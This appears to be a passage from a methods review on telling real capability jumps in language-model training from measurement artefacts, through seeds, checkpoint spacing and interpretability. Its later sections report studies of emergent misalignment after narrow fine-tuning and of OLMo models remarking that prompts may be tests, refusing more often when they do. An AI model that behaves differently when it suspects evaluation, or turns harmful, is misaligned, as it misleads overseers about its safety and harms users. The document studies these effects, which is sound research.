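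The margin itself would be more informative here because all 494 problems follow the same kind of sequence, so a single change in how strongly the model continues sequences could move every margin at once. If the margins had a standard deviation of 1 nat across problems, their average would have to fall by about 4 nats for accuracy to drop from 81 per cent to zero. Plotting the average margin over training would show whether a change of that size was unusual.

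Trouble following instructions is the easiest explanation to dismiss. A model can fail a test because it rambles or writes its answer in a form that the marking program can't read. Comparing the probabilities of two fixed answers avoids this, and every test did so except the one with biographical facts, where the model had to write its own answers.

The reversal was real, but its cause is uncertain. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which one prevails. In a small experiment, they continued training one checkpoint on text chosen to favour either sequence-following or real arithmetic, and the model settled into the intended behaviour. When they used random text instead, it kept switching between the two.

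This shows that data can steer the model, but not that differences in data caused the original reversals. The training text was randomly shuffled, so neighbouring stretches should have been very similar. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a stretch of 20 billion tokens contains 20 million documents. A type of document that makes up 1 in 10,000 would appear about 2,000 times, a count that would typically vary by only about 2 per cent between stretches.

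### How much ordinary scores fluctuate

*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) seems at first to contradict the finding that ordinary benchmarks are stable. The study followed seven models, with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, as they trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and source code, mostly testing a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Scores kept fluctuating in every task category except translation, eight of the nine. Larger models' scores were not consistently steadier.

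The two results differ mainly in scale. Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's training, the standard deviation was 2.9 points for multiple-choice scores and 0.5 points for mathematics scores. Curves with this little variation look nearly flat on a plot from 0 to 100 per cent. An 81-point fall is 28 times the larger standard deviation.

Nishida and colleagues also found that answers to many questions kept switching between right and wrong, even late in training. When answers switch independently, most of the changes cancel out. If each of 494 answers were a coin toss, the score would nearly always stay between 45 and 55 per cent. A fall from 81 per cent to zero requires about 400 answers to change from right to wrong, which suggests a common cause.

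Their measure of instability can serve as a yardstick for a suspected jump. For scores L₁ to L_m at m checkpoints, it is the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next:

(|L₂ − L₁| + |L₃ − L₂| + … + |L_m − L_(m−1)|) / (m − 1)

A researcher can calculate how much scores usually change between checkpoints outside the onset interval and compare that with the change inside it. If scores normally move by 2 points, a rise of 5 is unremarkable, however small its binomial error.

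### What repeated seeds can settle

Training the same model again with a different seed shows whether a jump comes from the training recipe or is specific to one run. But an artefact of exact-match scoring, a logarithmic axis or widely spaced checkpoints will recur with every seed, so a jump that replicates may still come from the measurement.

The choice of seed often matters little for averages over ordinary benchmarks. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 per cent, a spread about as large as the variation between neighbouring checkpoints of one run. For *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, changing only the initial weights in ten and only the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied more between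 the last checkpoints of a run also tended to vary more between runs (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). A single run can therefore give an indication of which benchmarks are sensitive to the seed.

This shortcut can fail for abilities that a run either gains or doesn't. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the scores formed two peaks, one for runs that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one for runs that hadn't. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A plot with one run per size could show either a jump or a smooth rise, depending on which seeds the researcher used.

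The same pattern appeared when models were trained to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Most of the 80 runs of the six-layer model scored near 100 per cent on sentences where the two rules gave different answers, but some scored near zero, so hardly any runs were close to the average.

General loss did not reveal the split. In the MMLU experiment described earlier, the distribution of training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, unlike the distribution of loss on the questions. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a post about the Pythia experiments of Baherwani and colleagues, also reports that models of the same size had similar training losses but very different abilities.

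Researchers could also use intermediate checkpoints from many seeds to estimate how fast runs improve. Suppose 200 runs gain an ability at times spread evenly over 10,000 steps, and each transition takes w steps. At a checkpoint in the middle of that period, about w / 10,000 of the runs will be partway through. If four of the 200 runs are partway through, w is about 200. One checkpoint per run is enough, though with so few runs in transition the estimate would be rough.

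Language models are expensive to train, so researchers can run far fewer seeds. Baherwani and colleagues studied 50 small Pythia models, with ten seeds at each size, and 45 of these had been trained by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) for *PolyPythias*. Even ten runs leave considerable uncertainty. If all ten gain an ability, the Wilson interval for the chance that another run would do so starts at 72 per cent, compared with 44 per cent if three out of three gain it.

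Van der Wal and colleagues found training largely stable across seeds. Models with similar scores still disagreed on many individual questions. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled near 0.5. For most of the benchmark results, the researchers tested checkpoints 10,000 steps (about 21 billion tokens) apart after step 3,000, so a brief reversal could have fallen between two tests.

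In two of the ten largest models, the loss spiked and accuracy dropped suddenly. A researcher with only one of these runs might have taken the drop for a normal stage of training, but the other eight runs show that it wasn't. The loss spikes also suggest a general disturbance rather than a decline in one particular skill.

### How averaging hides a jump

Plots of repeated runs often show only an average, which can make sudden jumps look like a smooth curve. Suppose ten runs each go from 0 to 1 in a single step, the first at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000 and so on up to step 10,000.

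| Training step | Runs that have jumped | Average score | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5,500 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8,500 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10,500 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The average takes 8,000 steps to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, although no run ever scores between 0 and 1. The large standard deviation in the middle of the rise suggests that the runs jumped at different steps, because ten runs that improved gradually together would all score near 0.5 there. Many plots show the standard error instead, which is only about a third as large here.

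The median does jump in this example, but only when the middle runs do. With ten runs, a plot of the median and the middle half of the scores can also leave out two failed runs completely. Van der Wal and colleagues plotted their benchmark results this way, but they also plotted the ten largest models individually, which made the two sudden drops visible.

Averaging neighbouring checkpoints has a similar effect within one run. Wang found that averaging answers over five checkpoints made it much easier to tell which of two training runs was better. Nishida and colleagues showed that averaging the weights reduces fluctuations, since the combined model's score is roughly the mean of the individual checkpoints' scores. But a five-checkpoint average spreads a jump over five intervals, so it shouldn't be used to judge how abrupt a change was.

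It is better to draw every run as its own thin line, then make a second plot with each run's onset at zero on the horizontal axis. In the example, all ten curves would coincide and the jump would be obvious. Runs that never gained the ability have no onset to align, so the plot should include a count of them.

Aligning runs can also create a jump out of noise. If a researcher lines up ten flat, noisy curves, like those in the search for the largest rise, at their biggest increases, the average curve will have a step of about 13 points at the point of alignment. Researchers can prevent this by using half of the questions to find each onset and the other half to draw the curves, in which a real jump will still appear.

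## Looking inside the model on either side of the jump

If a jump passes all the controls described so far, the behaviour really changed abruptly, but the mechanism behind it may have been developing for much longer. To find out, researchers have to measure the model's internals at several checkpoints around the jump and alter parts of the model to see which ones produce the ability.

### Transplanting attention patterns

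Baherwani and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind on language models, using the fifty small Pythia models described earlier. The tasks were repeating a sequence of numbers, finishing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right one of two names to end a sentence. They counted an ability as present if the right token was the model's most probable next token on a single test prompt. When the final checkpoint passed, they used bisection to find the first checkpoint that did, and dated the onset to the midpoint between that checkpoint and the previous one. For example, they would date an ability absent at step 5,000 and present at step 6,000 to step 5,500.

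They then compared the attention heads at these two checkpoints. Each attention head outputs a product, S × V. The attention pattern S gives the weight that each position in the text puts on itself and every earlier position, and V holds the information the head can collect from each position. The researchers ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's pattern. Next, they ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with the recorded one. Everything else, including V, still came from the earlier checkpoint.

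They first discarded heads whose attention to the first token had increased at every position, because attention often collects there for reasons unrelated to the task. They ranked the remaining heads by how much transplanting each one's pattern raised the probability of the right token, then transplanted the patterns of the top 16 together. This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints, while transplanting fewer heads closed less of it.

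Some of the patterns are easy to interpret. On the number sequence, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing it, one on the previous token and the other on the token the model should copy. On the sentence with two names, a head that had put much of its weight on John, the wrong answer, moved most of it to Mary.

### What the transplant shows about cause

The transplant is stronger evidence than timing alone, because the ability appeared when the researchers changed the attention patterns. It also suggests that the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed to produce the right answer once it was given the right attention patterns.

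However, an attention pattern can contain much of the solution. If a copying head attends to the right number, its pattern already identifies the answer. That pattern also depends on the layers below the head in the later checkpoint. If a change in layer 3 caused a head in layer 8 to attend to the right position, transplanting the layer 8 pattern would restore the ability without the change in layer 3. The experiment therefore identifies a bottleneck, which may not be the part of the model that changed first.

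The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, which makes a large recovery more likely. Selecting the heads on one prompt and testing them on another would be fairer. In the 410-million-parameter models, two prompts for the copying task shared 6 of their top 16 heads on average, compared with the one or two expected by chance, but the overlap ranged from 2 to 10 across seeds. The onset varied between prompts within one model, so a test with many prompts could show a more gradual rise than any single prompt does.

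Baherwani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on a small artificial task, which was to read 16 random bits and produce 16 new ones that each depended on a fixed subset of the originals. When each subset contained three bits, the loss fell in sharp drops. During the drop they examined closely, two attention heads began to attend to the right subset for one output bit. When each subset contained eight bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. After the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000. The difficulty of finding the right attention pattern therefore held back learning on this task, though real text has no single right pattern that researchers could supply in the same way.

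### How fast the patterns formed

The transplant doesn't show how fast the patterns formed, because it uses only the two endpoints, which can be 1,000 steps apart. The result could be the same whether the patterns formed in ten steps or over nearly the whole interval.

Attention weights can also exaggerate how abrupt a change was. A head gives each position a score, then uses softmax to convert the scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose there are 100 positions and all the wrong ones have the same score.

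| Score of the right position minus the others | Attention weight on the right position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 80% |
| 8 | 97% |

Even if the difference in attention scores grows at a constant rate, the attention weight rises mostly in the middle of the range. A head whose attention looks almost uniform may already be a quarter of the way to its final score difference. Internal measurements therefore need the same check as capability metrics, and plotting the scores before the softmax would help show whether the head changed as abruptly as its weights.

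Baherwani and colleagues also trained several 160-million-parameter models and tested them every ten steps for 5,000 steps. They used these runs to study whether early training on artificial data makes abilities appear sooner, but the same spacing would suit a study of how quickly a mechanism forms. A researcher could take the patterns from a series of checkpoints across the onset interval and transplant each set into the same early checkpoint. A steady increase in the recovered probability would suggest that the mechanism formed gradually, and a sudden one that it formed abruptly.

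### Hidden progress in grokking

Grokking, described earlier, is the best-known case of a mechanism that grows long before the behaviour changes. Networks in these experiments learn a single task, so the loss on unseen examples measures the same ability as accuracy. The two jump together, so comparing them can't distinguish a specific change from a general one. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether anything was happening earlier.

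In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The model trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but it generalised to the other pairs only after about 10,000 epochs.

By examining the trained weights, the researchers worked out how the network does the sum. It represents each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds the angles. For inputs a and b, the score of each possible answer c is approximately

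score(c) = Σ α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum runs over five values of k, called the key frequencies, and α_k is the strength of each. Every cosine is largest when c is the correct remainder, so the five waves reinforce each other there and mostly cancel elsewhere. Removing any one key frequency from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent.

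This gave the researchers two ways to track the mechanism during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies and a constant term are kept in the output, so it falls as the general solution develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed from the output, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
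|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Flat | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The general solution was therefore developing for about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. The drop came when weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which analyses two-layer networks, also describes weight decay removing the frequencies that the final solution doesn't need.

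No one could have used these measures to anticipate the jump during the original run, because Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the finished network. They also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. The restricted loss curve bends when the test loss begins to drop, so even the hidden progress was not perfectly steady.

### Sparse parity

Hidden progress doesn't require memorisation. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on fresh random examples throughout, so there was no fixed training set to memorise. Each input was a string of n values, each 1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of the values at k fixed positions, which the network had to discover. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. Finding two of the three positions doesn't help predict the answer,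 because the unknown third value is equally likely to be 1 or −1.

Most of the networks showed no visible progress for a long time, then their error fell rapidly. The evidence suggests that they didn't find the right positions by random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any later one, so some runs should have finished almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended heavily on the initial weights and much less on the examples the network happened to see.

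Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that training can strengthen the relevant weights from the start. They proved that, in an idealised network with continuous training, the error still stays at 49 per cent or more for almost all of the time before the network succeeds. In a plot on Windows on Theory, the weights on the relevant positions also grow more gradually than the loss falls.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose three equal weights w each start at 0.1, and the network's response to the right combination is their product, w³. Early in training, gradient descent increases each weight in proportion to the product of the other two, so in suitable units of time dw/dt = w² and w(t) = 1/(10 − t).

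| Time | Each weight | Response to the right combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

By time 5 each weight has doubled, but the response is still below 1 per cent of its final value. The weights also grow faster over time, so the hidden progress starts early but is far from constant. A researcher who saw only the response would conclude that the whole change happened in the last unit of time.

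### Quiet features in ten algorithms

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for hidden progress in transformers that learned standard algorithms, such as adding binary numbers or searching a network of connected points. They trained 18,544 models on ten tasks, without repeating examples. On six tasks, the best loss for a given amount of compute barely improved or fell slowly as compute increased, then dropped rapidly. They saw similar drops within single training runs.

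Each algorithm has intermediate values, such as whether to carry a 1 in binary addition, so the researchers could check whether a model represented them before it could solve the task. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read these values from the model's internal activity, and compared them with probes trained on a model with random weights. The probes detected several of the values while the loss was still flat or falling slowly. For addition, multiplication and one other task, the values for the earliest positions usually appeared first.

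A probe can detect information that the model never uses. The researchers therefore removed the direction the probe had found in the model's activity and measured the effect on accuracy. The table shows this effect for addition, in percentage points relative to removing a random direction.

| Feature removed | 16-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | −41.2 | −50.4 | −75.1 |
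| Next bit of the first number | 0.0 | −92.7 | −6.4 |

The carry mattered at every length. The results for the next bit were much less regular, perhaps because some models keep the same information in more than one place. On multiplication, removing the carry lowered the score by 20.3 points, but there was again almost no change from removing the next bit.

These removals show what the model relied on after the jump, because accuracy can fall by 93 points only in a model that already solves the task. They don't show that the quiet features caused the jump. Naidu and colleagues also found that many quiet features became harder to detect in models trained with more compute than the jump required, which might mean that those models had switched to another representation. A better test of cause would be to remove the carry repeatedly during the flat period and check whether this delays the jump.

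### Dividing training into stages

Restricted loss and linear probes work only if researchers know what to look for. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used a measure that doesn't require this knowledge, the local learning coefficient λ, which describes how much the weights can change without raising the loss. As ε approaches zero, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor.

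If a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², the values of w with a loss within ε of the minimum span a width of 2ε^(1/2), so the coefficient λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near the minimum, so the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. If the weight doesn't affect the loss at all, λ is zero. A lower coefficient therefore means that more of the weights can vary freely, and one can think of the model as simpler.

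Language models have too many weights for the researchers to calculate this volume directly. Instead, they started from each checkpoint, changed the weights in many small random steps that favoured low loss and stayed near the checkpoint, and measured how far the loss rose on average. A small rise means a low coefficient. They then looked for points in training where the coefficient briefly stopped changing and used these to divide training into stages.

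They applied this to a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, then used other measurements to find what changed in each stage.

| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and how to use position in the text |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
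| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, which complete the copying mechanism |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The third and fourth stages are both part of the induction transition, and the in-context learning score changed in the fourth. The heads involved had begun to connect earlier, in the second stage, before the researchers could measure any effect on the model's output or attention patterns. The mechanism therefore took much longer to form than the score took to change.

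These stages have a simpler explanation that doesn't need the theory behind the coefficient. Copying needs both kinds of head, so each is much more useful once the other is working. Each therefore speeds up the learning of the other, as the weights do in the parity example. Progress is slow while both are weak, fast once both are useful, and slow again when little remains to learn. This predicts an S-shaped curve without any special change in the shape of the loss landscape.

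Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages with other seeds, but they leave open whether changes in the coefficient cause the changes in the model. The coefficient fell in the third stage, although the example transitions in their theory all involve a rise. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanies the paper, calls this fall mysterious. It also acknowledges that the theory assumes a point where the loss has stopped changing with the weights, and that a language model isn't at such a point during training. The researchers identified pauses from the slope of the curve against the logarithm of training time, so a different axis could change which pauses count.

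The coefficient is therefore more useful for choosing which checkpoints to examine than for classifying a jump. If it changes while the scores stay flat, a researcher can examine those checkpoints more closely, but still has to find out what changed.

### An early sign and a late one

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe tested whether hidden progress can predict when an ability will appear. He trained 45 small transformers on an invented language in which each token depended mainly on the one before and in which passages often repeated. Thirty of the models differed only in their seeds and could learn to copy repeated passages. He designed the other 15 so that they could not learn to do this.

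Howe compared two possible warning signs of copying. One was the internal precursor, a previous-token head whose score passed 0.1. The other was the training loss falling below 2.077 nats, a threshold he chose with hindsight to make the loss as good a warning sign as possible. He counted copying as present once two consecutive tests scored at least 2 nats, the same threshold as in Pythia.

| Warning sign | Rank correlation with onset | Median lead |
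|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

The rank correlation measures whether the runs with the earliest warnings were also the first to copy. Both signs did equally well on it, but the loss usually crossed its threshold just before copying appeared, and in at least one run 25 steps afterwards, so the correlation alone would have made the loss look like an early warning. The timing was probably this close because repetition was common in the training text. Learning to copy therefore lowered the loss a great deal, and passing the loss threshold was almost the same event as gaining the ability.

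The small improvement in copying before the jump had almost no correlation with the jump's timing (−0.03), so early behaviour could not replace the internal measurement as a predictor. Howe used 15 of the runs to calibrate a forecast based on the precursor, with a range of 300 steps, and the onset fell within that range in all of the other 15. Onsets across the 30 runs were spread over 1,750 steps, so the forecast was much better than predicting the same onset step for every run.

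Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the lead of 975 steps. Howe replaced the fixed lead with a predicted range for the onset, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the precursor appeared. This range contained all five onsets in a new test with another learning rate, but it is much less precise. A precursor at step 5,500 would give a range from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, nearly as wide as the whole spread of onsets in the original runs.

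### Runs that cannot gain the ability

A precursor that comes before every jump can still be a poor warning if it also appears in runs that never jump. Howe tested for this with 15 blocked runs. Ten used the same language without repeated passages, so there was nothing to copy. The other five had only one layer, too few for the induction mechanism. None of the 15 learned to copy, and the precursor gave no false alarms.

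Howe had expected the precursor to form even without repetition. It didn't, because the current token was enough to predict the next one and attending to the previous token didn't help. He therefore designed a second language in which the previous token did help with prediction. The precursor head then formed in all ten blocked runs, at steps between 650 and 4,400, because it was useful for that prediction, even though none of the runs could learn to copy.

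Howe's remedy was to require both the precursor and a small improvement in copying at the same test. In ten runs that could learn to copy, this combined sign appeared in exactly the same order as the onset of copying, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. It gave no false alarms in any of his 33 blocked runs, but by the Wilson formula the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 10 per cent.

The same control would strengthen the study of quiet features. A researcher could train a model on a task with binary numbers that never requires the carry, and see whether a probe can still find the carry. If it can, finding the carry in a model learning addition would be weaker evidence that the model was about to succeed.

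Developers of the largest models usually have one run and no blocked version to compare it with. Howe suggests they could in principle make a blocked version by removing the training data an ability depends on or by changing the architecture. For an unfamiliar ability, they would first have to find out which data to remove.

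## Applying the controls to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Almost all the jumps described so far happened while a model was learning to predict text. Developers then train the model further so that it follows instructions, reasons through problems or refuses harmful requests. Jumps can happen during this stage too, but loss on a fixed set of documents no longer measures progress towards the training goal.

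Three methods are common. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers, and the loss usually covers only the answer's tokens. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model trains on pairs of answers and learns to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more probable.

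None of these methods rewards the model for predicting novels or news articles, so a model that learns to answer in short numbered steps may get worse at predicting ordinary documents while it improves at its new task. Loss on those documents then measures how much of its earlier skill the model has kept. A sudden rise in this loss is still a useful sign of general damage, but a flat loss curve doesn't show how quickly the model was learning the new task.

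### Substitutes for fixed-document loss

Each quantity below can rule out one explanation for a jump, provided that it keeps to its own trend during the onset interval.

| Measured at every checkpoint | Explanation it can rule out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out fine-tuning examples | The model was learning the training data unusually fast | Reinforcement learning often has no example answers |
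| Divergence from the starting model | The model's answers were changing unusually fast in general | A change of style can swamp a rare behaviour |
| Reward on held-out tasks | The model was improving unusually fast at the rewarded task | The reward may be all-or-nothing, and the model may exploit flaws in it |
| Score on an unrelated benchmark | The whole model got better or worse | The benchmark may be too easy or too hard to register a change |
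| Share of answers in a valid format | The scoring program became able, or unable, to read the answers | It doesn't measure what the answers contain |

Held-out fine-tuning loss is the closest equivalent to the original control. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a similar comparison to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In most cases, harmful behaviour increased logarithmically as loss on the fine-tuning data fell. They also trained one model on the same data with several learning-rate schedules and looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower loss gave less harmful answers. The largest of these differences shrank as the evaluation sample grew, as noise would. In that experiment, how well the model had learned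 the narrow data largely determined its broader behaviour. A sudden rise in harmful answers might therefore just reflect a sudden fall in fine-tuning loss.

Divergence measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the model before fine-tuning. At step t it is

D(t) = mean of [ln p_t(answer | prompt) − ln p_0(answer | prompt)]

where p_0 is the starting model's probability and the mean covers answers that the checkpoint at step t writes to a fixed set of prompts. Suppose that the share of answers opening with a greeting rises from 10 to 90 per cent, while the share containing a harmful suggestion rises from 1 to 5 per cent. If the two are independent, the greetings add 1.76 nats to the divergence and the harmful suggestions add 0.04. The harmful behaviour has become five times as common but accounts for only 2 per cent of the total, so a smooth divergence curve could easily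 hide a jump in it.

Runs can also be plotted against divergence instead of training steps. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that misalignment appears in far fewer steps under supervised fine-tuning than under reinforcement learning. Each supervised step may change the model much more, and plotting both runs against divergence would help show whether this explains the difference.

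### Spoken evaluation awareness in OLMo 3

Some models write in their reasoning that a request may be a test. Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute found that OLMo 3.1 Think did this nearly twice as often as OLMo 3 Think (both have 32 billion parameters). Refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common in answers that included such a remark, which could make a model look safer in tests than it is in use.

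Ai2, the developer, reports in its announcement *Olmo 3* that it made the newer model by resuming the older one's reinforcement learning for 21 days, so the two releases are widely spaced checkpoints from one run. If the rate went from 4 to 8 per cent between them, for example, it could have risen steadily, jumped in a single day, or reached 12 per cent and fallen back.

In June 2026, two researchers used OLMo's intermediate checkpoints to trace changes during training. They gave each checkpoint the same 444 prompts: 100 each from the safety benchmarks Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA, and 44 from AgentHarm. Each checkpoint answered every prompt eight times, and another language model searched the checkpoint's reasoning for remarks about possibly being tested.

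| Stage | Checkpoints tested | Rate of remarks about a test |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5, from step 0 to 656,000 | About 1.2% of completed reasoning at the last one |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Several | High, with a slight decline during the stage |
| DPO | 1 | Much lower |
| Reinforcement learning | 10, from step 50 to 2,300 | Rises about 1.5-fold on average, and 2- to 2.5-fold on Fortress |

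The ten reinforcement-learning checkpoints show an uneven rise instead of one large jump. They are 250 steps apart on average, so smaller jumps could have occurred between them. Scores on the five benchmarks mostly rose and fell together, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain all of the changes. Noise still matters for any one benchmark, because eight answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. The researchers put the effective sample at about 200 answers for each score. At a score of 10 per cent, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, so a 5-point change on one benchmark between neighbouring checkpoints could be chance.

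The 1.5-fold rise doesn't contradict the reported doubling. The doubling compares two releases on a larger set of benchmarks, while the 1.5-fold rise is measured from near the start of reinforcement learning, well before the first release.

The pre-training result shows why the rate of valid output matters. Early checkpoints couldn't produce reasoning in the required form, and the last one did so in 68 per cent of its answers. If 1.2 per cent of completed reasoning had always mentioned a test, the share of all answers mentioning one would still have risen from zero to 0.8 per cent because the model had learned the format. To avoid mistaking this for a real increase, the researchers reported the rate both among completed reasoning and among all answers.

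The large increase before supervised fine-tuning is easier to miss. The last pre-training checkpoint had a rate of about 1 per cent, but a commenter noticed that the base model used for fine-tuning was already at about 15 per cent. Between the two, Ai2 had trained the model on a further data mix and then on long documents. Another reader tested checkpoints from those stages and found that most of the increase came during the long-document stage. Someone who compared only the last pre-training checkpoint with the fine-tuned model would have credited the whole rise to fine-tuning.

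There is another wide checkpoint gap between the base model and step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning. *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a public set of checkpoints from cbai-eval-awareness, covers a repeat of the first 100 steps, with checkpoints at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100.

With only one DPO checkpoint, nobody can tell whether the rate fell suddenly or gradually during that stage. Its cause is also uncertain. The researchers compared 6,735 safety prompts that appeared in the data for both stages. Remarks about a test occurred in 21 per cent of the fine-tuning answers, 8 per cent of the preferred DPO answers and 1.6 per cent of the rejected ones. They suggested that the rate fell because 8 per cent is less than 21. But DPO learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. In a simplified model with one probability p for making such a remark, training ends at

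logit(p) = logit(p_0) + [logit(a) − logit(b)] / β

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), p_0 is the starting probability, a and b are the rates in preferred and rejected answers, and β is a positive setting that limits how far the model moves. Since a is larger than b, the remarks should have become more common. Something else about the preferred answers may have reduced them.

Controls such as fixed prompts and a single judge for every stage strengthen the study. Some questions prompt both suspicion of a test and refusal. To find out whether awareness of a test affected refusals, the researchers therefore compared answers to the same Fortress question with and without a remark about testing. The difference in refusals grew overall during reinforcement learning but varied a lot between checkpoints.

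General improvement is harder to exclude. Ai2 reports that scores rose between the two releases by at least 5 points on a mathematics competition, 4 on logic puzzles and 20 on one test of following instructions. Measuring these abilities and the held-out reward at the same ten checkpoints would show whether they rose along with awareness of testing.

The length of the reasoning needs a control too, because a model that writes more has more chances to mention a test. If every 1,000 tokens had a 2 per cent chance of containing such a remark, increasing the reasoning from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens would raise the share of responses with a remark from 10 to 18 per cent. Counting remarks per 1,000 tokens would show whether length explains the increase. Another limitation is that all the results come from a single training run.

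### When emergent misalignment appears

Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, and tested the open models during training. Each open model trained on 5,400 code examples in 43 steps. For the test, it completed 240 sentences three times each, and another model scored every completion from 0 to 10 for alignment with human values.

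They also fine-tuned a copy of each model on secure code and subtracted one score from the other. This is a stronger control than an unrelated benchmark, because both copies learn to write code and go through the same number of steps. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* makes the same subtraction, since some problems, such as hallucination, increase with any fine-tuning.

Held-out coding problems measured progress on the narrow task, writing insecure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the alignment gap stayed near zero up to step 8, when the model had made 93 per cent of its eventual progress on that task. The gap then widened sharply. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had made 75 to 100 per cent of their progress by the last checkpoint without a significant gap. The models therefore learned most of the narrow skill before the gap appeared, though a score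 near its maximum can hide further learning. Loss on held-out examples of insecure code would show whether DeepSeek-V3.1 was still learning after step 8.

The onset dates also depend on how many completions are scored. Schreiber and Goldstein took the latest checkpoint where the gap was not statistically significant (p of 0.05 or more) as the last safe one. Suppose the gap grows by 0.05 points per step and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2.5. The gap then becomes significant at about step 5 with 720 independent completions from each copy, but at about step 10 with 180. The same problem affects the final results, where a gap of 1.34 points in one run did not count as misalignment (p = 0.205) but a gap of 1.00 in another did (p < 0.001). A minimum gap chosen in advance, with error bars at each checkpoint, would give a more meaningful onset interval.

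The order of events also depends on the training data. When the models learned from reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned, at a much earlier stage of learning the task. Medical advice overlaps with the test's questions about safety and harm, so learning the task and failing the test were no longer clearly separate events.

### How the judge's cutoff changes the curve

Turner and colleagues (2025), in "Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment", used a threshold metric that counted an answer as misaligned if a judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table shows what such a cutoff can do to a steady decline in scores, assuming they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points.

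| Checkpoint | Mean alignment score | Answers below 30 | Answers below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 75 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 3 | 60 | 2% | 25% |
| 4 | 45 | 16% | 63% |
| 5 | 30 | 50% | 91% |
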